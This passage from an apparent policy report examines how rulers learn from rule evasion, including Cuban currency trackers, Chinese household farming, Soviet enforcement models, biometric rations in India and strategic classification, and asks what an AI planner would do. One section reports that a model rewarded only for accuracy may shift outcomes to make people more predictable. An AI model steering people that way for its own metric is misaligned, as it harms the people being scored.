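The official rate followed the street rate closely for most of the year, but the gap opened again in the autumn, when the street rate rose faster. On 21 November, Sardi put the street dollar at 950 pesos in *Sigue el alza desenfrenada del dólar en Cuba; alcanza los 950 pesos*. A rival index from the news site CiberCuba stood at 958 that evening, although Fernandez (2026) warns in *Informal Currency Market in Cuba Sees Rise in Dollar and Euro* that a change of method may explain part of the index's rise over the month. The agreement between the two figures is only mild support for either, because trackers that use similar listings can share the same errors.

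A better check comes from a licensed private exchange house that opened in Santa Clara in late August as part of a government pilot. It bought dollars at 710 pesos and sold them at 730, when elTOQUE's rate was 700. A firm that pays 710 with its own money is unlikely to think a dollar is worth much less. It may have based its prices on elTOQUE's rate, but it would soon have gone out of business if nobody had wanted to buy at 730.

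Publishing a rate could still make the peso fall faster, by telling everyone at once that others are selling. But Cuba had other troubles in 2026, including a fuel crisis and wider American sanctions, which elTOQUE reported in the spring. Cubadebate had said that real events of this kind were missing in 2025. Silencing the tracker would not end the fuel crisis or the sanctions, and people would have to ask around to find the price.

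The floating rate shows that the central bank learned something from the street price, even while state media attacked the site that published it. But the bank responded too slowly for people selling dollars. On 2 November, anyone who exchanged a dollar officially got 132 pesos less than the street price. The government also dropped price caps in June 2026, when President Miguel Díaz-Canel admitted that they had often made products disappear, according to elTOQUE.

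### Why some rulers learned

All of these governments faced economic trouble, so a crisis alone doesn't explain which ones learned. In 1961 Anhui was coming out of a famine far worse than the drought of 1978, villages were using the same contracts, and the provincial leader supported them. But Mao turned against the practice, and the leader lost his post in 1962. In Vietnam, the party secretary of Vinh Phuc province allowed household contracts in 1966 and had to recant two years later. Local officials protected the evaders in both cases, and the evidence for the contracts was probably as good as it was later. What changed was mostly the national leadership. After Mao died, China's new leaders staked their authority on raising living standards, so they cared more about a bigger harvest than about keeping farming collective.

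Local discretion also kept the workaround alive long enough to produce a harvest that somebody could measure. If Chen had enforced the rules in the first week, the county would have recorded an offence but had no harvest to record. An official who can spare one team in 3,000 is in effect running an experiment, though Chen may only have wanted to avoid trouble.

Competition between regions then helped the practice spread. Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, describes a system in which the centre appoints local leaders, lets them run most of the economy, and tends to promote those whose regions grow fastest. Local leaders therefore had a reason to experiment, and the damage from a failure stayed local. Xu finds that almost all of China's successful reforms began as local experiments. But leaders also copied each other out of fear, which spreads mistakes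 as quickly as successes. Unger saw that provincial leaders, after years of purges, were afraid of being the last to adopt the new line.

Some of the difference also comes from what people were evading. One village can try household farming while the next keeps its production team, and officials can compare the harvests. A province can't easily have its own exchange rate, because dollars would move to wherever they fetched more. Cuba's central bank therefore had no local trial like Xiaogang's to study, only a disputed national price for the dollar.

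These cases are a biased sample. Historians write about Xiaogang because the rule changed. Where officials punished a useful workaround early, there may be no record that it was useful, so nobody knows how often rulers miss such signals.

### Could a planner simply ask?

An AI planner might get the same information legally. It could survey people, read their complaints, let them bid for what they want, or run experiments. These methods would provide much of what a planner learns from evasion, without anyone having to risk a fine.

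Surveys work well once somebody knows what to ask. China's government restricted the periodic redistribution of village land in 1993 and again in 1998, but villagers kept doing it. In 2008 Unger helped design a survey in which students from Anhui questioned people in their home villages. Of 476 village groups, 95 percent had redistributed land at least once since 1984, and the students' neighbours were evidently willing to tell them so. A government survey of household contracts in 15 provinces in 1981 also helped win over officials. But both surveys covered practices that already existed. Someone writing a questionnaire in 1977 would have asked farmers which form of collective work they preferred, not whether they wanted household contracts.

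Complaints can show that there is a problem without showing how to fix it. People knew that Xiaogang was hungry because its villagers had a reputation for begging. Complaining also takes little effort, so a planner can't easily tell a serious grievance from a mild one. Bids measure how much people want something better than complaints do, but people can bid only for what is on offer.

Experiments have the same limit. Xiaogang was already in the county's trial of group contracts, and the official list of options went no further than groups. The villagers tried an option that nobody had been allowed to list, and they could hardly have applied for permission, because the party banned it in its own texts for almost two more years.

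Evasion also requires people to take risks or spend money. The people who signed the Xiaogang pact risked prison, which is much stronger evidence than a survey answer that they expected the new method to work. The shoemaker's customers show that they value a pair of shoes at 16.25 or more by paying that much. But people who take such risks tend to be bold, desperate or well connected. A planner who learned only from evaders would learn little about a cautious family with the same needs, or about one that couldn't afford the street price.

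A planner could copy some of these advantages by inviting people to propose exceptions to its rules. To discourage frivolous proposals, it could ask them to give something up in return. The Xiaogang villagers did this in their pact when they offered the full quota and gave up their claim to relief. If a planner had accepted every such offer for a year, even when it wasn't convinced that the method was sound, it would have discovered household farming and no one would have had to break the law.

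This works only if people believe that the planner won't use what they reveal against them. A team that delivers seven times its quota has shown how much it can grow, and it has good reason to expect a higher quota next year because of the ratchet effect from section 3. Chinese farmers worried about this kind of reversal even after the contracts became legal, so in 1984 the government extended the terms to at least 15 years. Such a promise would be harder to believe from an AI planner that can revise its rules every night.

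## Deciding what to suppress when detection becomes cheap

Soviet inspectors missed most evasion, so Soviet leaders rarely had to decide how much of it to stop. A planner whose software can compare millions of records overnight must decide. Some of the people it catches will have taken goods meant for others who were waiting, but others will have been keeping a factory running or will have done nothing wrong.

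### When evasion pays

Suppose a shop assistant can make 50 rubles by selling a delivery out of the back door, and the fine is 400. If *c* is the chance that inspectors catch the sale, it pays as long as

400*c* < 50,

which means as long as *c* is below 12.5 percent. This assumes that the assistant keeps the 50 rubles even after paying the fine. If inspectors confiscate the money, the threshold falls to about 11 percent.

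A government could double the fine instead of hiring inspectors, which would lower the threshold to 6.25 percent. But officials have to apply the penalty, and they may refuse. In the 1940s Soviet law made it a crime to quit a job without permission or to turn up late. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, notes that by the end of the decade previously loyal officials were refusing to enforce these laws. If inspectors catch one sale in ten, a fine of 400 rubles costs the seller 40 rubles per sale on average. If the fine rises to 800 rubles and officials apply it in only a third of cases, the average cost drops to about 27 rubles.

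Employees also risk their jobs. Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, models an employee who can obey, shirk or steal, and who loses the job after disobeying. Suppose the job pays 10 units a month, and the employee values each month's pay at 90 percent of the month before. Keeping the job is then worth

10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

Theft would be the better choice if the thief could be sure of getting 150 for the stolen goods, but the thief needs a buyer or a partner, who may refuse to pay after receiving them. Theft is worth it only if the chance of getting paid, which Harrison calls "honour among thieves", is above two-thirds. Courts won't enforce an illegal sale, so a ban discourages large deals between strangers even where inspectors are scarce. It does much less to discourage small, quick deals between people who know each other, which is one reason *blat* lasted so well.

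### Why inspectors left so much alone

Enforcement was expensive. Harrison's 2002 paper models a ruler who chooses whether to monitor producers. Monitoring prevents theft, and it also lets the ruler reward hard work and punish slacking. The ruler gains from doing all of this if there is a reward *r* such that

*f* + *s* − *m* > *r* > *e* − *p*.

The left side is the most the ruler can afford to pay, where *f* is the extra output from hard work, *s* is what producers would otherwise steal, and *m* is the cost of monitoring. The right side is the least the producers will accept, which is what the extra effort costs them, *e*, minus the penalty for slacking, *p*.

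Suppose that hard work adds 30 units of output and takes effort the producers value at 20, that they would steal 10 if unmonitored, and that the penalty is 8. If monitoring uses up 25 units, any reward between 12 and 15 is enough for the producers and still worthwhile for the ruler. If monitoring uses up 30, it is worthwhile only with a reward of at most 10, but the producers won't work hard for less than 12, so the ruler does better to stop monitoring and let them steal.

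Harrison thinks Soviet monitoring costs rose after the war, because products became more varied and more people worked in services, whose output is hard to measure. Nobody recorded the full cost, so Harrison uses Communist Party membership as a rough substitute, since party members checked on managers in every workplace. Membership rose from 3 percent of adults in the mid-1930s to 9 percent in the late 1980s, but many people joined to help their careers, so it is probably a weaker measure of monitoring than it seems.

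Inspectors could also take part in the conduct they were inspecting, and each layer of inspectors needed another to watch it. In the mid-1930s Stalin assigned the security police to watch the inspectors, and mass arrests of officials followed. Labour was so scarce that managers struggled to find punishments that worked on ordinary employees, and Harrison reports that managers and workers colluded throughout Soviet industry.

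Many officials also tolerated the loyal corruption described in section 3 because they needed the plan met, so a manager swapping cement for bearings faced a lower risk than one selling cement to build a dacha. In the example with the 400-ruble fine, if inspectors report every private sale they find but only one in four of the factory swaps they find, swapping stays profitable until they find half of all swaps.

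Strict enforcement doesn't always breed resentment. Harrison cites the economic historians Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff, who compared food controls in Britain and the United States during the Second World War. Britain spent more on enforcement and prosecuted even small offences, and its people complied more and largely accepted the restrictions as fair. American enforcers had too few resources, rule-breaking became common, and the system decayed. Britain also took care to have the rationed food in the shops, which must have made the rules easier to accept. Still, people put up with a shortage more readily if they can see that their neighbours aren't getting around it.

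### What crackdowns did

Early Soviet leaders tried to suppress the private food market altogether. According to Harrison, the shortages that followed forced them to let people sell food from their own plots. Later crackdowns had more mixed results.

Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, from 1985 to 1988, is the strongest case for suppression. The government cut production, closed shops, shortened selling hours and raised prices by 25 percent in 1985 alone. People began distilling at home, and bought so much sugar that many regions had to ration it. But home distilling replaced only part of the lost vodka. According to a medical review, *The association between alcohol use, alcohol use disorders and tuberculosis (TB)*, estimated drinking, including moonshine, fell from 14.2 litres of pure alcohol a person in 1984 to 10.7 in 1987.

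*Alcohol-Related Morbidity and Mortality* reports that male deaths from circulatory disease fell by 9 percent over the same years, after adjusting for age. Deaths from tuberculosis among Russian men of working age fell by a quarter. By 1993 drinking had returned to 14.5 litres, and male tuberculosis deaths had risen by 71 percent from their 1987 level. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so alcohol can't explain all of that rise. *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, by the economists Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller, offers a better test by comparing Russian regions from 1970 to 2000. It links the campaign to substantially fewer deaths, and finds that the regions where drinking and deaths fell most during the campaign had larger increases afterwards.

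So the crackdown saved lives even though people evaded it on a huge scale. It ended because it was unpopular, caused sugar shortages, and cost the state one of its main sources of revenue.

The campaign against "unearned incomes" went worse. In May 1986 the government tightened the rules against people who used state fuel or vehicles for private gain, rented out housing, or engaged in speculation and bribery. Local officials often went after easier targets, and in the Volgograd region they smashed the greenhouses where families grew tomatoes for sale. Six months later, the government passed a law encouraging individuals and families to work for themselves, and by the end of 1987 about 150,000 people were working in new cooperatives. There are no good figures for how much illegal income the campaign stopped, but since illegal production tended to grow under Gorbachev, any effect was probably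 small or brief.

North Korea tried to destroy the traders' savings. On 30 November 2009 it announced that people had to exchange 100 old won for 1 new won. At first each household could exchange only 100,000 old won, worth perhaps 30 or 40 dollars at the street rate, so a trader who had saved a million won lost nine-tenths of it. The government also closed markets, banned foreign currency, and promised state employees the same number of new won as they had earned in old won, in effect a hundredfold pay rise. State shops didn't have enough goods for them to buy. The price of rice rose more than tenfold within months, markets reopened early in 2010, and the prime minister reportedly apologised.

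The reform hurt small traders most, because wealthier traders and officials were more likely to hold dollars or Chinese yuan. Everyone else learned from the reform to do the same, which left the government with less control over money than before.

More recently, the North Korean state has tried to take over the grain trade by expanding state grain shops since the start of the decade and restricting private sales of rice and maize in the markets. Outside reports suggest that the shops sell below the market price but often run out. They also describe deaths from hunger in some areas in early 2023 and steep rises in the market price of rice in 2024 and 2025. The border closure during the pandemic and the falling won contributed to both, so nobody can say how much harm the grain rules did alone. But families who had relied on market traders needed the state shops to have grain as soon as those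 traders stopped selling.

### Fingerprints for rations

India has tested digital enforcement on a far larger scale than most countries. Its public distribution system sells subsidised grain through local dealers, some of whom keep part of it to sell privately. In the state of Jharkhand, the government began requiring customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop checked against Aadhaar, the national biometric ID. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) had the requirement introduced first in randomly chosen areas so they could compare these with the rest.

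The fingerprint check alone didn't measurably reduce theft, but it cut benefits by about a tenth on average for households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, nearly a quarter of the total. One likely reason the check had no measurable effect on theft is that it targeted the wrong offence. It stops a dealer from inventing customers, but not from giving a real customer 20 kilograms and recording 25, because the customer's fingerprint still matches.

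The state then began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and sent that much less. This targeted the dealers directly, and theft fell sharply. But many dealers had sold that grain months earlier, and they passed the cut on to their customers. The researchers estimate that between about a fifth and a third of the state's savings came from households receiving less. Over both reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point, out of roughly 15 million in the areas studied.

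The economist Jean Drèze and several co-authors had called the fingerprint requirement "pain without gain". In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and co-authors call the researchers' summary of their own results misleading and argue that the stock checks were too short-lived to change that verdict. The state dropped the checks within months, so they can't count as a lasting reduction in theft. Still, records of what the dealer had received and sold exposed the theft, while records of who had turned up mostly created a new risk that honest people would go hungry.

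Biometric checks don't have to exclude people. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar also compare Jharkhand with an earlier reform in Andhra Pradesh, where the state used biometric smartcards to pay pensioners and people on a public works programme. Theft from the works programme fell by about 40 percent, and workers got their money faster. The state let people who had no card, or whose card failed, collect their payments the old way. Thieves could exploit this exception, but evidently not enough to cancel the benefit. Safeguards come first in the researchers' advice, which draws on more than a decade of such work.

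### Scoring claims for fraud

Machine learning can pick out likely evaders before anyone checks their identity or their stock. *Catch me if you can* (Hauser, Greene and DeCelles, 2025) reports an experiment in which a US state used it on unemployment claims. Claimants had to report each week whether they had worked, because any earnings reduced their benefit. A model scored the fraud risk of every weekly claim from 1 to 100, based on details such as the claimant's last industry and behaviour on the website. The experiment ran for three weeks in 2016 and covered 22,457 claims from 9,833 people.

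The state randomly assigned some claimants to see a message whenever they reported no earnings. One version said that 98 or 99 out of 100 people in their county reported accurately, and others mentioned audits, penalties or the effect on other unemployed people. Across all claimants, the messages had no clear effect. But in the top fifth of the risk scale, 7.07 percent of claimants who could see a message disclosed earnings, compared with 3.52 percent of those who could not. In the top tenth, the figures were 8.52 and 3.37 percent. A plain reminder without these arguments had no significant effect.

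Hauser and colleagues measured disclosure, not fraud. Even with the messages, about 93 percent of the riskiest claims reported no earnings, and nobody knows how many of those were honest. Stopping every payment in that group would have cut off an unknown number of people who had no work. Because the state in the study only showed them a message, an honest claimant with a wrong score lost a few seconds. The gain was modest too. Claimants reported about 23,000 dollars in extra earnings over three weeks, or 4 dollars each time a high-risk claimant saw a message, and they might learn to ignore a message they see every week.

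Two cases that came to light in 2025 went further than sending a message. Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because government travel records suggested they had left for good. Thousands of them still lived in Britain. Some had come home by a route the records missed, and others had booked a flight and never taken it. In a pilot, the authority had also checked payroll data, which would have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain, but it dropped this check when it expanded the scheme. The scheme used simple record matching, not machine learning, but an AI planner relying on the same records would have had the same problem.

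The other case, described by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners, is Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The first version wrongly flagged migrants too often. Developers corrected for this, but in a live pilot the model wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women instead. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems, and the city dropped it. Amsterdam had taken more care than most, consulting experts and welfare recipients and testing for bias before it used the model, which makes its failure more discouraging.

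### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms if most transactions are honest. If 2 percent of a million transactions are evasive, a detector that catches 95 percent of them correctly flags 19,000. If it also flags 1 percent of the 980,000 honest transactions, that adds 9,800 false alarms, so about a third of all flags are wrong.

The proportion gets worse as enforcement succeeds, because there are fewer evaders left to find.

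| Evasive share of transactions | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 68% |
| 0.2% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |

A planner that punishes on a flag alone should therefore expect its penalties to fall more on honest people as it succeeds. If each evasive transaction costs the programme 50, stopping 19,000 of them saves 950,000. The 9,800 false alarms do more harm than that if each costs an honest household more than about 97, and losing a month's grain could easily cost a family more. This comparison leaves out both the value of deterring future evasion, which could be large, and the cost of correcting the mistakes.

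A second check helps a great deal if it uses different information from the first. If it confirms 90 percent of the flagged evaders and 5 percent of the flagged honest people, 17,100 correct flags and 490 wrong ones remain, so fewer than 3 percent are wrong. A second check that uses the same faulty travel records will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. In the example with a gain of 50 and a fine of 400, the 12.5 percent threshold assumed that honest people are never fined. If they sometimes are, the threshold applies only to the extra risk that evasion adds. When a crude detector leads to fines for 30 percent of evaders and 20 percent of honest people, evasion adds only 10 percentage points of risk, so it is still profitable even though an evader's total risk is well above 12.5 percent.

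### Would AI close the safety valve?

Some evasion helps the system survive by relieving shortages or discontent. People who fear that AI would end this have a good argument. Software could track every delivery and payment, and unlike a Soviet inspector, it wouldn't overlook evasion in return for a share of the goods. It also wouldn't excuse a good manager because the ministry needed tractors, unless somebody had instructed it to.

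Cheaper monitoring also gives a ruler more reason to monitor. In the example from Harrison's model, suppose AI cuts the cost of monitoring from 25 to 5. That is less than the 10 units that producers would steal, so monitoring pays for itself even if nobody works harder. The producers still accept a reward of just over 12, so nearly all of the 20 units saved go to the ruler. Without monitoring, the producers could have stolen 10. Now they get just over 12 for work that costs them 20, and they work only because refusing would bring a penalty of 8. Harrison argues that the Soviet system collapsed when enforcement became too expensive. A government with cheap enforcement might have lasted longer, even if its plans were bad.

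The model treats theft as a pure loss to the ruler, so it leaves out the *tolkach* who finds the missing bearings. If AI stops these deals, a manager whose plan is wrong needs some other remedy. The obvious one is bargaining with the planner, which Harrison's 2005 paper discusses. Suppose a manager spends 5 units on preparing a case for a better plan. If the planner accepts it, the manager gets the 5 back and gains another 10. If the planner refuses, the manager loses the 5. Making the case is worthwhile if the chance of success is above a third. The planner should accept if it expects the correction to be worth more than the 15 units it gives the manager. Soviet managers had less reason to bargain while they could fix a bad plan quietly. A planner that ended the quiet fixes and also refused most requests would get more failed plans.

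One reason to doubt that AI would end these workarounds completely is that people would shift towards ones it can't detect. Take the shop in section 4 that had 100 units, of which 40 went to the queue, 20 to customers of resellers, 20 to people who paid bribes and 20 to the assistant's friends. Suppose software stops the resale and the bribes, and the assistant gives half of those 40 units to more friends. The queue now gets 60 units and the friends get 40. People in the queue are better off, but anyone who had relied on paying extra, such as a nurse who worked during shop hours, now needs to know the assistant.

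The people who own and run the software can also be bribed. An official could take money to exempt a shop from checks or to raise the score that triggers an alert. In Colombia, cheating moved to the people who entered the data once decisions were made by formula. AI enforcement might likewise replace thousands of small bribes to inspectors with a few large ones to administrators. The large bribes would be easier to investigate if someone outside the system could read its logs, and harder if nobody could.

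Finally, rulers may not want to stop what they can see. North Korean officials collect fees from the markets that their government periodically attacks. A ruler with complete records could keep tolerating useful trades while holding evidence against everyone who took part. A manager who knows the planner has recorded their illegal swaps has good reason not to complain about anything else.

So the most likely result is a smaller safety valve that fewer people can use. Ordinary resale and paid moonlighting would be the easiest to stop, favours among the well connected would be the hardest, and the ruler's friends could expect leniency. This is worse than closing the valve equally for everyone, because the people best able to press for a change in the plan would need that change least.

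When inspectors were expensive, they left small offences alone because they had no time for them. An AI planner has no such limit, so it will ignore small offences only if somebody decides which ones to ignore and writes that rule into the system. A rushed designer will probably leave that rule out.

### What to stop, tolerate or legalise

Easy detection is most valuable against evasion that takes goods from people who have no other way to get them. The Jharkhand dealers stole from families poor enough to qualify for subsidised grain, and a planner that could have stopped the thefts without cutting anyone's ration should have done so. Such theft can't be defended as a safety valve, because it worsens hunger instead of relieving it.

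Whether to suppress other kinds of evasion depends mainly on the tests from section 6, which ask whether the activity adds to supply and who loses by it.

| Activity | Usual effect | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers keeping back rations | Poor households go short | Stop, by checking the dealer's stock |
| Staff taking bribes for places or goods | People who can't pay wait longer | Stop, and narrow the gap between official and street prices |
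| Private growing and evening repairs | More goods and services | Legalise |
| Factories swapping spare materials | Corrects the plan, but may leave another factory short | Legalise and record |
| People reselling their own ration | Gives poor people cash, but may harm their health if they sell medicine | Legalise for ordinary goods |
| Occasional favours between friends | Small losses that are hard to prove | Tolerate single cases, and look for patterns by office |

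Some cases fall between these rows, such as the television repairers who took private orders at state workshops. If the planner can't tell whether such work adds to supply, it should first compare the harm from wrongly stopping it with the harm from wrongly allowing it. Stopping a useful repairer leaves people with broken televisions, while missing a thief loses the state some parts, so it is safer to err toward tolerance. For insulin, it is probably safer to err toward suppression.

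A planner should also have replacement goods ready before it closes a market. The Soviet government had already learned this about food when North Korea closed its markets in 2009 without enough goods in the state shops. If private traders sell a town 40 tonnes of grain a month, the planner can require the state shops to sell an extra 40 tonnes a month for several months before it bans anyone. The town still needs the traders if the shops can't do that, but if they can, many of the traders will have left by then and a ban may be unnecessary.

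A planner should use the mildest response that works against the evasion it decides to stop. It can ask someone a question based on a score, as the American state did, and withhold a luxury based on two independent checks. A human should review the case before the planner stops anyone's food or income, and the payments should continue until the reviewer has decided.

All of this assumes the planner wants people to have what they need. When a government starves people, as Stalin's did in Ukraine, they are better off if it can't find their grain.

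## Designing allocation rules that hold up when people respond

Enforcement does little about people who adapt to a rule without breaking it, such as the drivers in section 5 who logged off together before flights landed. A planner can instead predict how people will respond to a rule and choose one that still gives good results when they do.

### Allowing for the response in advance

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and the Contestant can then spend money or effort to change the details the rule uses. The Jury wants to accept the people who qualified before the Contestant changed anything. In one example, a school admits children by the number of books in their homes, because children with more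 books at home tend to do better at school. Parents who learn about the rule can respond by filling an attic with unread books.

Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, because those children do well. A place is worth 400 to any family, and a book costs 10. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, since 40 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school requires 101 books, every home that started with at least 62 will qualify. If it requires 140, only homes that started with more than 100 will qualify.

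The higher bar sorts the children correctly, but a home with 101 books now has to buy 39 that nobody will read. Researchers use the term "social burden" for the least effort that a qualified person needs to make to pass a rule. Sorting families correctly is also harder if some have less to spend. If poor families can afford only 19 extra books, no single bar works for both rich and poor. A bar of 140 shuts out poor children whose homes started with between 101 and 120 books. A bar of 120 lets them in, but it also lets in children from richer homes that started with as few as 81.

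Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books. They proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers a more modest goal, a rule that no small change would improve. Rough cost estimates can still help. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' classifier did better than a standard one even when their cost estimates were somewhat wrong and spammers adapted only a little.

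Keeping the rule secret, the usual alternative, is unreliable because secrets leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that people will try to game a rule even if they can't see it, as the workers who wrote longer captions for ChatGPT did.

### How far people shift

Many allocators add up points instead of applying a single bar. Suppose a score adds *β* (beta) points for each unit of some behaviour, and each point is worth one unit of money to the applicant. Changing the behaviour by *d* costs the applicant ½*cd*², so each further change costs more than the last. The applicant's net gain is

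*βd* − ½*cd*²,

which is largest when *d* = *β*/*c*. The score then rises by *β* times that, or *β*²/*c*.

When *β* = 2, a behaviour with *c* = 0.5 shifts by 4 units and inflates the score by 8 points, while a behaviour with *c* = 4 shifts by half a unit and inflates the score by 1 point.

If raising a score is equally hard for everyone, all scores rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. An allocator with a fixed number of places still picks the right people, although each applicant has wasted effort worth half the points gained. The ranking becomes less accurate when the difficulty differs between applicants. If one applicant has a *c* of 0.5 and another a *c* of 4, the first gains 7 points on the second without having a greater need for the good.

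Halving *β* to 1 reduces that advantage from 7 points to 1.75, because inflation depends on the square of the weight. This halves the effect of real differences between applicants but cuts the effect of false ones to a quarter. So when some people can easily change a behaviour, an allocator should usually reduce its weight, and only sometimes drop it.

Some of the changes people make in response to a rule are welcome. A student who studies for an entrance exam learns something as well as raising their score. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that rules based on features that cause the outcome can stay accurate after people adapt, and can give applicants and institutions similar aims. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies rules where the same action can improve both a person's score and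 their actual qualifications.

This is good advice for allocating training places or research grants, but it can backfire when allocating by need. A family that turns down work to qualify for a cheap flat has really become poorer, so the score is accurate but the rule has done harm. Rules that allocate by need are safer when they use things people can't easily change, such as a disability or last year's income.

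### Retraining on people who have adapted

A planner could skip forecasting how people will respond and instead update its model whenever their behaviour changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study when this works in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

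One of their examples, a biased coin, can be retold as a training course. If predictions had no influence, 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another would finish. But tutors give more help to students whose predicted chance of finishing is higher. Each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50 raises the student's real chance by a fifth of a point, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount.

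The model first predicts that 70 percent of the stronger group will finish, and 74 percent of the group do. Retraining raises the prediction to 74 percent, and 74.8 percent finish. Both figures soon reach 75 percent, and further retraining doesn't change them. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

The model with the smallest error isn't necessarily stable. In this example, the average squared error is lowest when the model predicts 83 percent for the stronger group and 17 percent for the weaker one, although the real figures are then 77 and 23 percent. These exaggerated predictions move help away from the weaker students, so more of them fail and the results become easier to predict overall. A planner that rewards its model only for accuracy may therefore reward it for making people's lives more predictable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this ability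 to steer people "performative power" and warns that firms can use it for profit.

Retraining settles if people respond mildly to changes in the model, and Perdomo and colleagues give conditions that guarantee it. If people respond more strongly, it may never settle. The data can also mislead, because the people a planner observes may respond differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. They find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning about it.

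### Phone scores in Kenya

Most of this work is theoretical, but in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tested the idea on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app like those of Kenyan digital lenders, which base loan decisions partly on how applicants use their phones. The app recorded calls, texts and other activity, and paid people each week.

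In some weeks the payment didn't depend on what people did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others the app paid or charged a random amount for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each evening text. The researchers compared these weeks to estimate *c* for each behaviour. The last column of the table applies the formula *β*/*c* to a payment of one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Extra actions a week for 1 cent each |
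|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to guess people's characteristics, such as income or intelligence test scores. They trained the ordinary rule as if behaviour would stay the same, and the robust rule to allow for the expected shifts. To guess income, the ordinary rule subtracted about 0.4 cents for each text sent, and the robust rule only 0.1 cents (plus a little for evening texts). Calls are harder to change than texts, and the reward for making them fell only from 0.63 cents under the ordinary rule to 0.54 cents under the robust one.

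Finally, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as being a high earner. Some people learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table shows the typical payment error across all the characteristics.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
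|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 percent. When people could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the ordinary rule's. An allocator that disclosed its formula and switched to the robust rule at the same time would therefore have had an error only 9 percent higher than if it had kept the ordinary rule secret. The robust rule's gain was similar among people whom the app had never paid for the relevant behaviours during training.

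The gain may well be smaller elsewhere. The researchers chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed for them, so these were probably easier to game than most. For income alone, the improvement was 5 percent and could easily have been due to chance. Phone use was also a poor guide to income to begin with, explaining less than 3 percent of the differences. A subsidised flat is worth far more than 10 dollars, and people might pay someone else to make the calls to get one, so costs measured with small payments could be badly wrong.

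Secrecy did confuse people. When Björkegren and colleagues hid the formula, only 39 percent of the measured changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75 percent when they disclosed it. Even after learning which features mattered, most participants in a user study reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) responded suboptimally. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) models applicants more realistically, without assuming they are perfectly rational. A planner shouldn't count on such mistakes lasting, because applicants may ask a language model where to put their effort, a case that *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) already models.

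Measuring how hard it is for people to change their habits takes months by experiment, but asking people to guess may be enough. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people how much a typical Kenyan would change various habits for money. The guesses matched the experimental results only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30. In simulations for income, a rule based on the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement. It achieved none for the intelligence test, though there was little room for improvement.

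The researchers also simulated an allocator that kept retraining, in a case they designed to make gaming severe. After a thousand rounds, it was still switching between two bad rules, one that relied heavily on an easily changed behaviour and one that hardly used it. Its squared error was never below 1,000, while the robust rule's was about 7.

### Food banks that bid

A planner won't have all the information people have about their own needs, however well it scores them. Feeding America, a network of more than 200 American food banks, used to offer each donated truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue. Head office knew how many poor people each food bank served but not what was already in its warehouse, so it might offer potatoes to a food bank in Idaho that had plenty.

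In 2005, Feeding America introduced a system that the economist Canice Prendergast helped design and described in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Each food bank receives an allowance of a currency called shares, based on the need in its area. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder pays in shares. Overnight, the system returns the spent shares to all the food banks, again according to need. A food bank with too many potatoes can sell them for shares. Bids can also be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.

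Food banks soon chose very different food from what they had been getting. Prendergast's later study, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), estimated that the change raised the value of the food by about a fifth. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds of food a year. Food banks with few local donors could get a lot of food by choosing items that took few shares, while well-supplied ones saved their shares for the few things they lacked.

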